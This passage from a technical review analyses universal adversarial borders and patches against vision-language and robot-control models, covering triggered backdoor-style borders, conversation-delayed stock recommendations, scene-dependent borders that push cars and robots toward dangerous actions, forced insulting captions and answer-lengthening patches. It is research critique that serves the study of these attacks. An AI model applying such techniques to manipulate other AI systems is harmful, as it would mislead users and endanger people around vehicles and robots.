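The geometric changes appear to have almost no effect, but only two of the three results count as evidence because the SVIT figures are identical to the VQAv2 ones, probably through a copying error. Cropping 6 pixels from every side would delete the border, so the crops must have been very slight or made before the border was added. In the second case, they didn't test the border's own robustness. The much thinner ImageNet borders of Żołna and colleagues lost much of their effect when the bordered image shrank by under 1%.

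Gaussian noise reduced the attack's success more, especially on the DALL-E set, where success fell by half. Lu and colleagues conclude that synthetic images are more sensitive to noise. BLEU@4 on that set also rose by almost 10 points, which suggests that the noise weakened the border's effect on ordinary answers as well as triggered ones. It is unclear whether the generated images or the particular border trained on them caused this. The tests don't include JPEG compression.

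### From a trigger word to a trigger topic

AnyDoor's trigger suits an attacker who can talk to the model, but an attacker who wants to mislead an ordinary user can't count on that user typing "SUDO". *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2026) therefore uses a topic as the trigger. When a user uploads a manipulated photograph, chats about other things, and later asks which stock to buy, the model recommends GameStop.

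Schlarmann and Hein's objective has the same two parts as AnyDoor's. One raises the probability of a normal reply to the user's first question, and the other raises the probability of the target after the trigger question. Here the trigger question follows a conversation, whose length varies during training up to a total of eight turns. They tested conversations of up to 27 turns on Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, and the attack succeeded in some cases for every model and target. On Qwen3-VL, a version with one prompt and one target, and without the normal reply or the conversation in its objective, failed almost completely after the first turn.

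They also use a stricter criterion, under which an attack succeeds only if the target appears after the trigger question and none of the target's keywords appear in any earlier reply. Lu and colleagues show a case in which LLaVA-1.5 wrote the target sentence without the trigger, but an average BLEU@4 score doesn't measure how often this happens. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV Cache* (2026) reuses Schlarmann and Hein's images, targets and prompts and applies the same criterion.

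A reply can pass the keyword check by avoiding the word "GameStop" and still describe the picture wrongly. To check for this, Schlarmann and Hein asked four people to judge 28 ordinary replies from successful attacks, and they rated the reply helpful in 95.2% of the judgements. The attack computes a new full-image perturbation for each photograph, with ε = 8, so its results don't show that one border could do the same for any image.

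*Semantic Router* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses a universal 6-pixel border, but the content of the image, rather than a trigger word, determines the output.

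## A border whose effect depends on what the image shows

AnyDoor's border has its intended effect only when the question contains a trigger word. In *Semantic Router* (ICML 2026), Li and colleagues trained a border that needs no trigger word, because the content of the picture determines the output. In one example, the same border makes a VLM answer "promontory" for one kind of image and "crayfish" for another.

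The motivating case is a car or robot that passes each camera frame to a VLM and acts on the answer. An attacker who wants to steer the car to a chosen place needs the VLM to give a different wrong answer for each scene on the way, but can't change the pattern between frames.

The attacker sorts training images into classes and assigns a target text t_c to each class c. Training then solves

minimise over d: the average, over classes c and images x in class c, of L( f( (1 − M)·x + M·d, q ), t_c )

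This is the replacing form from the first section, with the same d in every term and a different target for each class. Unlike AnyDoor's loss, it has no term that rewards normal answers. The tests use only images from the chosen classes, so they don't show what the border does to other images.

Earlier work on classifiers had already made universal patterns selective. *CD-UAP* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) trained one pattern that makes a classifier fail on a chosen group of classes and has limited effect on the rest. *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trained a pattern that moves one class to one chosen wrong label, for example "turn right" signs to "turn left". Half of each training batch came from the attacked class and half from other classes, whose labels the loss tried to preserve. The pattern covered the whole image with ε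 = 15 on the 0–255 scale. On two ImageNet networks, it moved about 73% of the attacked class to the chosen label, averaged over ten pairs of classes. It also gave that label to between 14% and 17% of the images from other classes, which suggests it is hard to confine a fixed pattern to one kind of image.

### A large shift and a small deflection

The same pixels can have different effects on different images because the model processes them together with the rest of the picture. Li and colleagues explain the result with an approximation. Let δ be the border on an otherwise black canvas, and let x be the photograph with its edge blacked out, so that the attacked picture is δ + x. Let φ be the function that turns a picture into the vector z in the model's second-to-last layer, shortly before the model produces a word. Then

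z = φ(δ + x) ≈ φ(δ) + J·x

The Jacobian matrix J describes how z responds to small changes in the pixels around δ. The first term, φ(δ), is the vector for the border alone and is the same for every image. The second term depends on the photograph. According to Li and colleagues, the first term is a large shift that moves all images to a distant region, and the second is a small deflection whose direction depends on what the image shows. The goal of training is a border whose shift ends where these deflections lead to the attacker's targets.

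The large shift agrees with earlier findings on classifiers. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) compared a network's scores for all classes when it was given an image alone, a pattern alone and the two added together. When the pattern was moderate random noise, the combined scores correlated strongly with those of the image alone (0.91). With a universal pattern trained for the label "sea lion", that correlation was close to zero, and the combined scores followed those of the pattern instead. They conclude that the pattern supplies the dominant features and that images behave like noise to it. These figures come from one randomly chosen image, though the paper reports further examples.

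With Li and colleagues' border, the part that looks like noise still carries information about the image's class. They trained a border on LLaVA-1.5 for five ImageNet classes, with 20 images and a one-word target for each class, and plotted the vectors z. The attacked images lay close together and far from the clean ones, but each class formed its own cluster within that group. The model gave a high probability to the assigned target in each cluster.

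Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 and with two to nine classes. The average cosine similarity within a cluster was at least 0.95, while the similarity between clean and attacked images was strongly negative. The tight clusters for each class are more informative than the negative values, because the vectors were first reduced with principal component analysis, which normally subtracts the overall mean. Two well-separated groups then tend to lie on opposite sides of zero, even if their original vectors pointed in similar directions.

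The model's features therefore still carry the meaning of the image, and the attack depends on this. If the border had erased every difference between a dog and a boat, no training could have made it produce a different target for each. Anyone with the attacker's list could work out from the wrong answer what kind of picture the model had received. The evidence covers only the differences between the chosen classes, so it doesn't show whether details such as colours or the number of objects also survive.

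This also changes how to interpret the shared stripes that VEV-UAP produced in the encoder. A large shift common to all images can occur with meaningless answers, as it did there, or with precise control. The shift's appearance isn't enough to tell whether the remaining differences between images are still usable.

### How far the images must move apart

The theorem in *Semantic Router* concerns the expansion ratio that such a border requires, meaning how much the model must enlarge the differences between images. A simplified case with two classes gives the idea. Suppose that the model's score for target t is w_t·z, and that the correct target for each image must win by a margin m. For an image x₁ of the first class and an image x₂ of the second, this requires

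(w₁ − w₂)·( φ(δ) + J·x₁ ) ≥ m

(w₂ − w₁)·( φ(δ) + J·x₂ ) ≥ m

Adding the two lines cancels φ(δ) and leaves

(w₁ − w₂)·J·(x₁ − x₂) ≥ 2m

The left side can't be larger than ‖w₁ − w₂‖ times ‖J·(x₁ − x₂)‖, so

‖J·(x₁ − x₂)‖ / ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≥ 2m / ( ‖w₁ − w₂‖ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ )

The ratio on the left is the factor by which the model stretches the difference between the two images. The common shift drops out of the sum, so it can't produce two different targets by itself, however large it is. The shift must bring z near the boundary between the two targets, and the photographs must then push z to one side or the other by a minimum amount. The border also affects the size of this push, because J is computed at δ and so changes with the border.

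The inequality is a necessary condition. It doesn't show that a border meeting it exists for a real model, or that a border that separates the training images will also separate new ones. It may explain why more targets are harder, since each pair of classes adds another such condition. Two targets give one pair, five give 10, and nine give 36.

The argument also depends on the linear approximation, which is exact only for very small x, and a photograph is a large change from a black canvas. Li and colleagues tested the approximation by moving away from δ along a direction v in steps of size α. On InternVL3, the relative error was at most 0.03 for α up to 1 and was 0.16 at α = 2. On Qwen2.5-VL, it reached 0.85 at α = 50, where the true and approximate vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.64. They therefore treat the formula as precise only near δ and as a qualitative guide further away.

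Real photographs are probably further away than any of these steps. If v has length 1 and pixel values run from 0 to 1, a plain mid-grey 336-pixel image corresponds to a step of about 290. So the formula is a useful description of what happens, but its support comes from the measured clusters, not the theorem.

### Training in normalised space, with a margin between targets

Li and colleagues' training method, SORT, makes two changes to the usual procedure for forcing an output.

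The first concerns which values the optimiser adjusts. Before a VLM processes a picture, it subtracts a fixed mean μ from each colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation σ. Earlier attacks adjust the pixels before this step. SORT adjusts the normalised values, u = (x − μ)/σ, keeps them within the range that real pixels can produce, and converts the finished border back to pixels. Li and colleagues argue that the loss is smoother in the normalised space and that the values there have more similar scales.

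The other change is to the loss. Training only to make the right target probable often left the model giving high probability to all the targets at once, and sometimes mixing the words of two targets in one answer. SORT therefore adds a margin term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

L = −log P(t_c) + λ · average over i ≠ c of max( 0, m − P(t_c) + P(t_i) )

P(t) is the probability the model gives to the text t for the current image, and λ = 1. The second term is zero once the right target is more probable than every other target by at least m.

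In this section, the attack success rate is the share of unseen test images for which the model's answer exactly matches the target for the image's class. The table shows the rates in per cent for a border 6 pixels wide. As a baseline, Li and colleagues adapted an earlier method for forcing one chosen output to work with several targets.

| Model, number of targets | Baseline | SORT without normalised space | SORT without margin term | Full SORT |
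|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 2 | 0 | 0 | 93 | 95 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 5 | 11 | 43 | 57 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 2 | 0 | 0 | 93 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 5 | 3 | 0 | 57 | 66 |
| InternVL3, 2 | 83 | 78 | 97 | 98 |
| InternVL3, 5 | 76 | 73 | 76 | 80 |

Working in pixel space instead of normalised space lowers the success rate by an average of 49.5 points across borders and corner patches, but the loss varies widely. On Qwen2.5-VL, the border fails completely in pixel space, while on InternVL3 with five targets its success rate drops by only 7 points.

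The 49.5-point difference may be partly due to a step that was too large for pixel space, rather than to a smoother loss. Normalisation only shifts and rescales each colour channel, so every border is available in both spaces and has the same loss in both. But CLIP's standard deviations are about 0.27, so a fixed step of 0.01 in normalised space moves a pixel by only about 0.0027. If the step is proportional to the gradient, the rescaling applies twice and the movement shrinks to about 7% of what it would be in pixel space. A pixel-space run with a suitably smaller step should therefore follow almost the same path, but the ablations don't include one.

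The margin term matters less. With two targets it makes almost no difference, and with five it adds 4 to 9 points for the border. The five-target test set has 100 images, so the smallest of these gains is four images. In Li and colleagues' training curves, the loss falls faster at first without the margin term but settles at a worse level.

With corner patches and five targets, full SORT does much better than the baseline only on Qwen2.5-VL (45% compared with 15%). It does slightly better on LLaVA-1.5 (49% compared with 47%) and no better on InternVL3 (82% compared with 84%). The baseline's 47% on LLaVA-1.5 is odd because it reached only 3% with two targets, which should be easier. Some of these failures are probably due to unlucky optimisation rather than a limit of the method.

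### How many targets one border can hold

The main tests used randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with 50 training images and 20 test images for each. Each target was a single word, the name of another class. The model was always instructed to "Describe this image".

A border that forced the same target on every image would be right for only one class, so the baseline is 50% for two targets and 11% for nine. The table shows these baselines next to the success rates of the 6-pixel border, all in per cent.

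| Targets | Same target for every image | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 95 | 93 | 98 |
| 5 | 20 | 63 | 66 | 80 |
| 9 | 11 | 42 | 31 | 48 |

On Qwen2.5-VL, the rate was 77% with three targets, 61% with four and 66% with five. The rise from four to five probably comes from the choice of classes or from differences between training runs. On LLaVA-1.5, the rate also differs between two experiments with the same border width and two targets, at 95% in the ablations and 85% in a later comparison of border widths.

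With nine targets, the border succeeds roughly three to four times as often as a fixed answer would. It still fails on more than half of the images, so a border of this size can't reliably handle nine targets.

The rates on the training images suggest two reasons for the decline. With eight targets, the border for Qwen2.5-VL produced the right target on only 55% of its own training images and 26% of the test images, so the optimiser could not fit the training set. The border for InternVL3 succeeded on 96% of the training images and 61% of the test images, so it could encode all eight targets but had partly overfitted to the training photographs.

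The number of training images matters for the same reason. With two targets and ten training images per class, the border for LLaVA-1.5 reached 100% on the training images and 10% on the test images. Always giving the same target would have scored 50%, so on most test images the model gave neither target exactly. With 50 training images per class, the test rate was 95%.

The border also works with longer targets. With two targets of ten words each, it made the models write the exact text for 83% of the test images on average. With 15 words, the rate was 78% on Qwen2.5-VL and 83% on InternVL3. With five targets of four words each, the average was 54%. Lengthening the targets seems to lower the rate less than adding more of them, perhaps because the model can continue a sentence after the first few words, so the border mainly has to make it start with the right ones.

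All of these results are white-box, and Li and colleagues found that their borders did not transfer between the three models. They added every border digitally and did not test the scenario of a sticker on the car's camera. They leave lighting and motion blur to future work.

### New questions and road scenes

A border trained on one instruction may not work for another, so Li and colleagues also trained borders and corner patches with 50 prompts and tested them with ten others. The average success rate was 84% on both Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, but only 14% on LLaVA-1.5.

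They suggest that LLaVA-1.5 is harder to control because its developers kept the vision encoder fixed and trained only a simple connection to the language model, whereas the other two models had all their parameters tuned together. LLaVA-1.5 is probably not resistant in general, since AnyDoor's border forced one sentence on it for most unseen questions with the trigger. The difficulty seems to come from combining several targets with many prompts. The attack did about as badly on LLaVA-1.5 when the new prompts came with the training images, so the unfamiliar questions caused the failure, not unfamiliar pictures. The success rate varied widely with the wording. For the border, it was 35% when the prompt asked for a summary of the image and 1% when it asked which colours dominated.

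Scenes along a road can look much more alike than ImageNet classes do. To test these finer distinctions, Li and colleagues built RIST, a dataset of more than 1,000 frames from 28 real videos. Fifteen are driving videos with five scenes each, such as a particular intersection. The other 13 come from a camera on a robot's wrist and have two scenes each. Every scene has ten similar frames, half for training and half for testing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model, chose the most dangerous action for each driving scene as the target. Hazardous actions for the robot scenes were chosen in the same way.

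Across the three models, the average success rate on the test frames was 62% for driving and 72% for the robot. Overfitting was clearest on InternVL3, where the borders succeeded on 100% of the training frames in both settings but on only 61% of the test frames for driving and 73% for the robot. Li and colleagues attribute the overfitting to the small training set, which they put at no more than 50 images. The driving set they describe has only 25, with five training frames from each of five scenes. They expect that using more images and randomly altering them would help.

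The test is also easier than it sounds because each border was trained for one video and tested on other frames of the same scenes. An attacker would therefore need footage of the exact route in advance. The results don't show whether a border trained on one intersection would take effect at other intersections.

The 2025 preprint, *On the Feasibility of Hijacking MLLMs' Decision Chain via One Perturbation*, described the attack as control over a whole chain of decisions. The ICML version describes attacks on "stateless" systems, which treat every frame separately. That description fits the experiments better, because they also score each frame separately. If the five scenes of a drive were independent and the attack succeeded in each 62% of the time, it would succeed in all five in about 9% of drives. The same calculation gives 52% for the robot's two scenes. The true figures could be higher,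 because a car records many frames of each scene, or lower, because one wrong turn would take the car off the expected route.

### Border width and corner patches

Li and colleagues define their budgets for an image of 300 by 300 pixels and scale them to each model's input size. The default border is 6 pixels wide and covers 7,056 pixels, or 7.8% of the image. The default corner patches are 20 pixels on a side and cover 1,600 pixels in total, or 1.8%.

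With two targets, the much smaller corners do about as well as the border. They reach 88% on LLaVA-1.5, 98% on Qwen2.5-VL and 100% on InternVL3, compared with 95%, 93% and 98% for the border. With five targets, the border is well ahead on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL and 2 points behind on InternVL3. With eight, the corners fall to 0% on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to the corners having fewer pixels, and the corners' success with few targets to those pixels being concentrated in one place.

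They then varied both sizes, with 2, 4, 6 and 8 targets. The next table gives the average success rate in per cent over the four numbers of targets, calculated from their results.

| Design on a 300-pixel image | Pixels altered | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border, 4 pixels | 4,736 | 29.3 | 33.0 | 55.3 |
| Border, 6 pixels | 7,056 | 62.0 | 58.3 | 76.0 |
| Border, 8 pixels | 9,344 | 78.5 | 71.8 | 86.0 |
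| Corner patches, 20 pixels | 1,600 | 54.5 | 44.5 | 80.5 |
| Corner patches, 30 pixels | 3,600 | 77.8 | 64.8 | 82.5 |
| Corner patches, 40 pixels | 6,400 | 81.8 | 82.0 | 89.0 |

A wider border helps most on images not used in training. On LLaVA-1.5 with four targets, widening the border from 6 to 8 pixels raised success on test images from 64% to 93%, while success on training images fell slightly, from 97% to 94%. With eight targets, widening it from 4 to 8 pixels raised test success on the same model from 22% to 56%.

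The default border beat the default corner patches because it covers a larger area. When the corner patches are enlarged to 40 pixels, they alter fewer pixels than the 6-pixel border and beat it in all 12 combinations of model and number of targets. On every model, they also have a higher average than the 8-pixel border, which alters almost 50% more pixels than they do.

This is some evidence against the idea that borders are strong because they touch so many visual tokens. On LLaVA-1.5's canvas, the 40-pixel corners become about 45 pixels wide. At that size they touch fewer tokens than the border but cover many of them completely. Complete control over a few dozen tokens may be more effective than partial control over a larger number, at least when the output must depend on the class of the image.

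## Borders compared with patches and occlusion

Semantic Router's corner patches outperformed its border at similar area, while AnyDoor's corner patches and border performed almost equally well. Each paper tested both designs on the same model with the same goal, which is unusual. Most attacks use one design, with their own model, goal and area, so comparing the strength of designs usually means comparing results from different papers. Those results also mix adversarial effects with the effect of hiding part of the picture.

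### The 2018 comparison of a border with two patches

Żołna and colleagues tried such a comparison when they introduced their border. They compared it with the two universal local-patch attacks they knew of, LaVAN by Karmon and colleagues and the adversarial patch of Brown and colleagues. The table shows the figures, all for ImageNet classifiers.

| Attack | Pixels altered | Trained to | Result |
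|---|---|---|---|
| Border, 1 pixel wide | under 2% | make the label wrong | 10.53% accuracy |
| Border, 4 pixels wide | under 7% | force a chosen label | 99.66% get the chosen label |
| LaVAN | about 2% | force a chosen label | 74.1% get the chosen label, 78.9% change label |
| Adversarial patch | at least 10% | force a chosen label | 90% get the chosen label |

They conclude that the border seems more effective per altered pixel, but warn that differences in shape, position and design make a direct comparison hard.

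Most of these differences favour the border. Karmon and colleagues trained each patch to force one label, and the 78.9% is only how often that patch changed the label at all. Żołna and colleagues trained the 1-pixel border only to make the label wrong. Brown and colleagues needed a patch that works in any position, which is much harder than training a border that always sits in the same place.

The two results for about 2% of the pixels also use different measures, accuracy for the border and the share of changed labels for LaVAN. Żołna and colleagues infer that LaVAN left its classifier with more than 10.53% accuracy. This is plausible, because 21.1% of the photographs kept their label and most of those labels were probably right. The border lowered accuracy from 76.13% to 10.53%, so it changed at least 65.6% of the labels. It may also have replaced wrong labels with other wrong labels,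 which could bring the total to about 90%. LaVAN's 78.9% lies within that range, so the share of changed labels doesn't show which attack was stronger.

Placement matters even more. The 10.53% is for a border added around the outside of the photograph, whereas a patch covers part of the photograph. When the 1-pixel border covered the photograph's own edge, accuracy was 43.78%. By the same calculation, that border changed between 32% and about 56% of the labels, clearly fewer than LaVAN's patch changed with about as many pixels. Its developers had trained it on shrunken photographs. At a width of 2 pixels, or 3.5% of the picture, the border covering the edge left only 3.2% accuracy, so at that width it is probably stronger than LaVAN's patch.

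### Solid patches compared with faint or scattered changes

Zheng and colleagues compared two universal patches for CLIP under more equal conditions. Both patches were trained on the same 1,000 Flickr30K photographs, measured 38 by 38 pixels (2.9% of a 224-pixel image) and always sat in the bottom right corner. Zheng and colleagues trained their own patch with the boundary-crossing method described earlier. The other came from AdvCLIP, an older method that trains a generator network.

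The table shows R@1 in per cent on the Flickr30K test photographs, with caption retrieval before the slash and image retrieval after it. For comparison, it includes the full-image perturbation with ε = 10. Zheng and colleagues trained this perturbation and the patch in the last column against image retrieval only.

| CLIP encoder | Clean | Full image, ε = 10 | AdvCLIP patch | Patch of Zheng and colleagues |
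|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 82.2 / 62.1 | 38.8 / 9.4 | 2.3 / 20.0 | 0.0 / 0.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.6 / 58.8 | 41.0 / 13.2 | 10.8 / 25.7 | 1.0 / 3.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 85.3 / 64.8 | 42.4 / 8.2 | 4.8 / 18.3 | 0.0 / 0.1 |

The patch does far more damage than the faint noise, especially to caption retrieval. On BEiT3, the full-image pattern also did less damage, leaving 17.7% of MSCOCO caption queries correct, compared with 0.2% for a patch. These results hold only for the budgets that Zheng and colleagues chose. AdvCLIP may also be able to do more damage than the table shows, because its results vary a lot with batch size.

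ViT-B/32 resisted the patch slightly better than the other two encoders. It divides images into squares 32 pixels wide, so the patch covers one visual token fully and three others partly. On the other two encoders, the patch covers four tokens fully and five partly. Control over fewer tokens may explain the difference, but Zheng and colleagues didn't vary the patch's size or alignment to test this.

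A smaller total area is enough to force a chosen word into a caption. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) attacks BLIP's captioning of 384-pixel images. BLIP's encoder cuts each image into 576 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and the attack changes the same three, five or seven squares in every image. The algorithm lists the squares that get the most attention in each photograph of a training batch and selects those that appear most often across the lists. It then optimises their pixels to make BLIP write "a picture of a" followed by the attacker's word.

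Parekh made the patterns from 20 Flickr photographs and tested them on 50 MSCOCO photographs. The target words included ordinary nouns such as "balloon", insults, and slang that word filters tend to miss. With seven squares, or 1.2% of the image, the average success rate for each group was 94% to 96%. It was 78% to 89% with five squares and 46% to 61% with three. The example captions suggest that a caption counted as a success if it contained the chosen word, as in "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle" for the word "bottle". The attacks are all white-box, and Parekh tested only BLIP.

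Parekh also tried a version that scatters the changes over single pixels. Averaged over six target words, it succeeded in 62% of cases with 30,000 pixels, 85% with 40,000 and 95% with 50,000, which is about a third of the image. Seven solid squares, totaling 1,792 pixels, do about as well as 50,000 scattered pixels. This 28-fold difference is rough because the two versions differed in batch size and number of training steps. The result is still consistent with Semantic Router, where corner patches had an advantage over the border.

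The same contrast appears with video. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *VIDDoS*, trained a universal patch that makes a video model write far too much. They had in mind a car that asks a model whether the driver should take over and then has to wait for the answer. Their loss has three parts:

- It raises the probability of a long, repetitive target text, with extra weight on its first words.
- It lowers the probability that the answer starts with "Yes", "No" or the end marker.
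- It lowers the probability of the end marker during the first few steps.

The patch sits in the same place in every frame, usually the bottom right corner, so that it doesn't hide the vehicles ahead or the traffic lights. The next table shows the average answer length of Qwen3-VL on driving videos, with answers limited to 512 tokens.

| Change to the video | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
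| Faint additive noise | 2.0 |
| Patch, 48 by 48 pixels | 94.5 |
| Patch, 96 by 96 pixels (default) | 172.6 |
| Patch, 96 by 96 pixels, random position | 104.2 |
| Patch, 224 by 224 pixels | 307.8 |

Tang and colleagues think that faint noise fails because video models pool information across frames, which averages the noise out. They don't give the strength of the noise in this test, and weak optimisation could also explain the failure. The differences between patch sizes are uncertain too, because the paper reports average lengths of 173, 395 and 487 tokens in three different tables for Qwen3-VL on the same driving dataset. It gives no frame size, so how much of the frame the patch covers is unknown. The largest patch would fill an image at CLIP's standard size of 224 pixels.

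The abstract reports a slowdown of more than 15 times, but that number seems to come from a delay of 15.4 seconds. The answer normally took 0.16 seconds, so the slowdown in that case was nearly 100 times.

The patch is universal only across similar videos. A patch trained on one driving dataset made LLaVA-NeXT-Video write 487 tokens on another driving dataset. On general questions about videos, the model wrote 63 tokens with the patch and 89 without any attack.

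### How much of the damage comes from hiding

An occlusion control allows an estimate. Write A₀ for the model's score on clean images, A_c for its score with plain colour or noise instead of the trained pattern, and A_a for its score under attack. The part of the loss that the control reproduces is

( A₀ − A_c ) / ( A₀ − A_a )

The rest of the loss depends on the trained pattern. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the effects of hiding part of the image and misleading the model may not simply add together.

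A 1-pixel border around the outside of a photograph hides none of it. In that setting, a black control border reproduces about 5% of the loss caused by the adversarial border, and a noise control border about 9%. Żołna and colleagues report no such control for the border that covers the photograph's edge, where it would matter more because that border hides part of the image.

Zheng and colleagues didn't use plain patches either, but AdvCLIP's patch can partly stand in for one because it covers exactly the same corner as theirs. On CIFAR-10, the ViT-B/16 encoder classified 90.1% of clean images correctly, 81.9% with AdvCLIP's patch and 10.7% with the patch of Zheng and colleagues, which is about chance. Unless AdvCLIP's pattern somehow helped the model, hiding the corner lowered accuracy by at most about 8 points, and the other 71 points of the drop must come from the pattern that Zheng and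 colleagues trained. The same argument is much weaker for retrieval, where AdvCLIP's patch also lowered performance substantially.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, control for occlusion more directly. They attacked vision-language-action models, which are VLMs that output robot movements instead of text. Their method, UPA-RFAS, trains one universal patch of 50 by 50 pixels for images of 224 by 224 pixels, so it covers about 5% of the picture. During training, the patch appears at random positions and angles. At test time, they put it in positions chosen in advance so that it wouldn't cover any objects in the scene.

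The main part of the UPA-RFAS objective pushes the surrogate's visual tokens away from their clean values. Another term draws attention from the words of the instruction to the patch. A third moves the patch's tokens towards phrases such as "pick up" and "left" and away from the actual instruction. The algorithm also adds faint noise to each training image to cancel as much of the patch's effect as possible, then trains the patch against the noisy images. This imitates a robust surrogate such as FARE, which gave Mei and colleagues better transfer.

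Lu, Yu and colleagues tested the OpenVLA model on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, with 100 attempts in each of four task groups. The model's success rate was 76.5% normally, 71.7% with random noise and 0.5% with the trained patch. Noise therefore reproduced about 6% of the loss caused by the patch, assuming that both had the same size and position. Noise lowered success from 84.7% to 71.2% in the group that tests spatial relations, but made almost no difference in the group that tests different goals.

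The control covers only OpenVLA, although UPA-RFAS is mainly meant to transfer to other models. The table shows the task success rate in per cent when the patch was made on an OpenVLA surrogate and the robot used another model. The surrogate was trained on either simulated tasks or recordings of real robots. The paper calls the second setting "physical", but both sets of scores appear to come from simulation.

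| Target model | No patch | Patch from simulation-trained surrogate | Patch from real-data surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft-w, tuned on all four groups | 98.3 | 5.8 | 40.3 |
| OpenVLA-oft, tuned on each group separately | 97.0 | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| π0, a different architecture | 92.0 | 86.0 | 83.5 |

Occlusion is unlikely to explain the losses on the first two models, which are far larger than the 4.8 points OpenVLA lost to a patch of random noise. The loss on π0 was 6 to 8.5 points, not much more than OpenVLA lost to noise. Without a noise-patch test on π0, this is poor evidence that the adversarial effect transferred.

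A control patch would also help to interpret the effect of size. With the real-data surrogate, OpenVLA-oft completed 79.8% of tasks when the patch covered 3% of the image, 61.5% at 5%, 39.0% at 7% and 20.8% at 10%. Lu, Yu and colleagues suggest that a large enough patch consistently overlaps the regions that matter for the robot's actions. A plain grey patch of the same size would overlap them too, so the trained pattern may account for a smaller part of the drop in task completion at 10% than at 5%.

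In the ablations, removing the feature objective weakened the attack the most. OpenVLA-oft completed 85.8% of the tasks without it and 61.5% with it. Removing the attention term, the phrase term or the cancelling noise changed the completion rate by 2 points or less.

### Covering the squares that matter most

The patches above mostly avoid the main subject. HardPatch does the opposite, which makes its occlusion control more informative. Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, assume an attacker who sees only the text that the model writes, with no weights and no probabilities. HardPatch is image-specific and works as follows:

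1. Divide the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells.
2. Black out one cell at a time and measure how much the model's answer changes, using CLIP's text encoder to compare the two answers.
3. Replace the cell that changed the answer most with random noise.
4. Try many small random changes to this noise, average those that moved the answer in the desired direction, and add the average to the noise. Repeat 100 times.
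5. If the attack hasn't succeeded, add the next cell on the list, up to four in total.

Four cells cover 8.2% of the image. A targeted attack succeeds when the answer's similarity to the target text exceeds 0.8, and an untargeted attack succeeds when the answer's similarity to the clean answer falls below 0.6. The control uses black cells without the trained noise. The table shows similarity to the clean answer on MSCOCO, averaged over image classification, captioning and question answering. The last column gives the ratio from above.

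| Model | No attack | Black cells | HardPatch | Part of the loss that black cells reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.557 | 16% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.538 | 20% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.544 | 18% |

Masking alone never reached the threshold for success. This was a demanding control in that the algorithm had picked the cells whose blackening changed the answer most. But black may be a mild choice, since the noise border of Żołna and colleagues reduced their classifier's accuracy about twice as much as the black one did. Ai and colleagues also don't state how many cells the control blacked out.

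Similarity scores can understate the effect of hiding part of an image. A wrong caption may still score above 0.9 against the correct one if only the main noun differs. The scale also starts well above zero, since clean answers averaged 0.43 to 0.45 against the target text "Unknown". Black cells raised this average to 0.46–0.48, and HardPatch raised it to 0.84–0.87.

Hiding part of a picture can easily make a model's answer wrong, but it is very unlikely to make the model write text the attacker chose. An occlusion control is therefore essential for untargeted attacks and less important for targeted ones such as AnyDoor, Semantic Router and the captions that Parekh forced. Hiding may still help a targeted attack by removing evidence for the right answer. When HardPatch used randomly chosen cells instead of the most influential ones, its average score for image classification on LLaVA-1.5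 fell from 0.875 to 0.729.

The choice of cells also makes HardPatch hard to turn into a universal attack. Ai and colleagues tried a universal version with the same cells and the same noise for every image and question. It needed more queries and more cells, and its targeted scores were lower. They explain that the location of the influential regions varies between images. They also chose this version's cells by their average effect on the whole test set, an advantage that a real attacker would lack.

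Several details of the paper are inconsistent. It sets a limit of 16 on the change per pixel (on the 0–255 scale), which makes little sense for cells whose content the attack replaces. HardPatch also has identical average scores under limits of 8 and 16, so the limit probably doesn't apply to the cells. The stated settings imply 200 trial patterns at each of 100 steps, or 20,000 queries per cell, but one table lists 150 queries for the attack. The claim that HardPatch needs few enough queries to be used against commercial models is therefore doubtful, although the paper reports scores of 0.76 on GPT-4V and 0.77 on Claude 3.5.

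### Which results a reader can compare

The table lists the designs with the results that bear most directly on area and hiding. All of them are universal except HardPatch.

| Design | Area | Content hidden | Model | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border outside the image, 1 pixel (Żołna and colleagues) | 1.8% | none | ResNet-50 | wrong label | accuracy 76.1% → 10.5% |
| Border over the edge, 1 pixel (Żołna and colleagues) | 1.8% | outer edge | ResNet-50 | wrong label | accuracy 76.1% → 43.8% |
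| LaVAN patch | about 2% | one corner | ImageNet classifier | chosen label | 74.1% get it, 78.9% change label |
| Adversarial patch of Brown and colleagues | at least 10% | varies with position | ImageNet classifier | chosen label | 90% get it |
| AdvCLIP patch | 2.9% | one corner | CLIP ViT-B/16 | wrong match | caption R@1 82.2% → 2.3% |
| Patch of Zheng and colleagues | 2.9% | one corner | CLIP ViT-B/16 | wrong match | caption R@1 82.2% → 0.0% |
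| AnyDoor border, 7 pixels | 8.2% | outer edge | LLaVA-1.5 | chosen sentence after a trigger | 90.5% on VQAv2 |
| AnyDoor corner patches, 48 pixels | 8.2% | four corners | LLaVA-1.5 | chosen sentence after a trigger | 87.5% on VQAv2 |
| Semantic Router border, 6 pixels | 7.8% | outer edge | LLaVA-1.5 | different chosen text per class | 62.0% on average |
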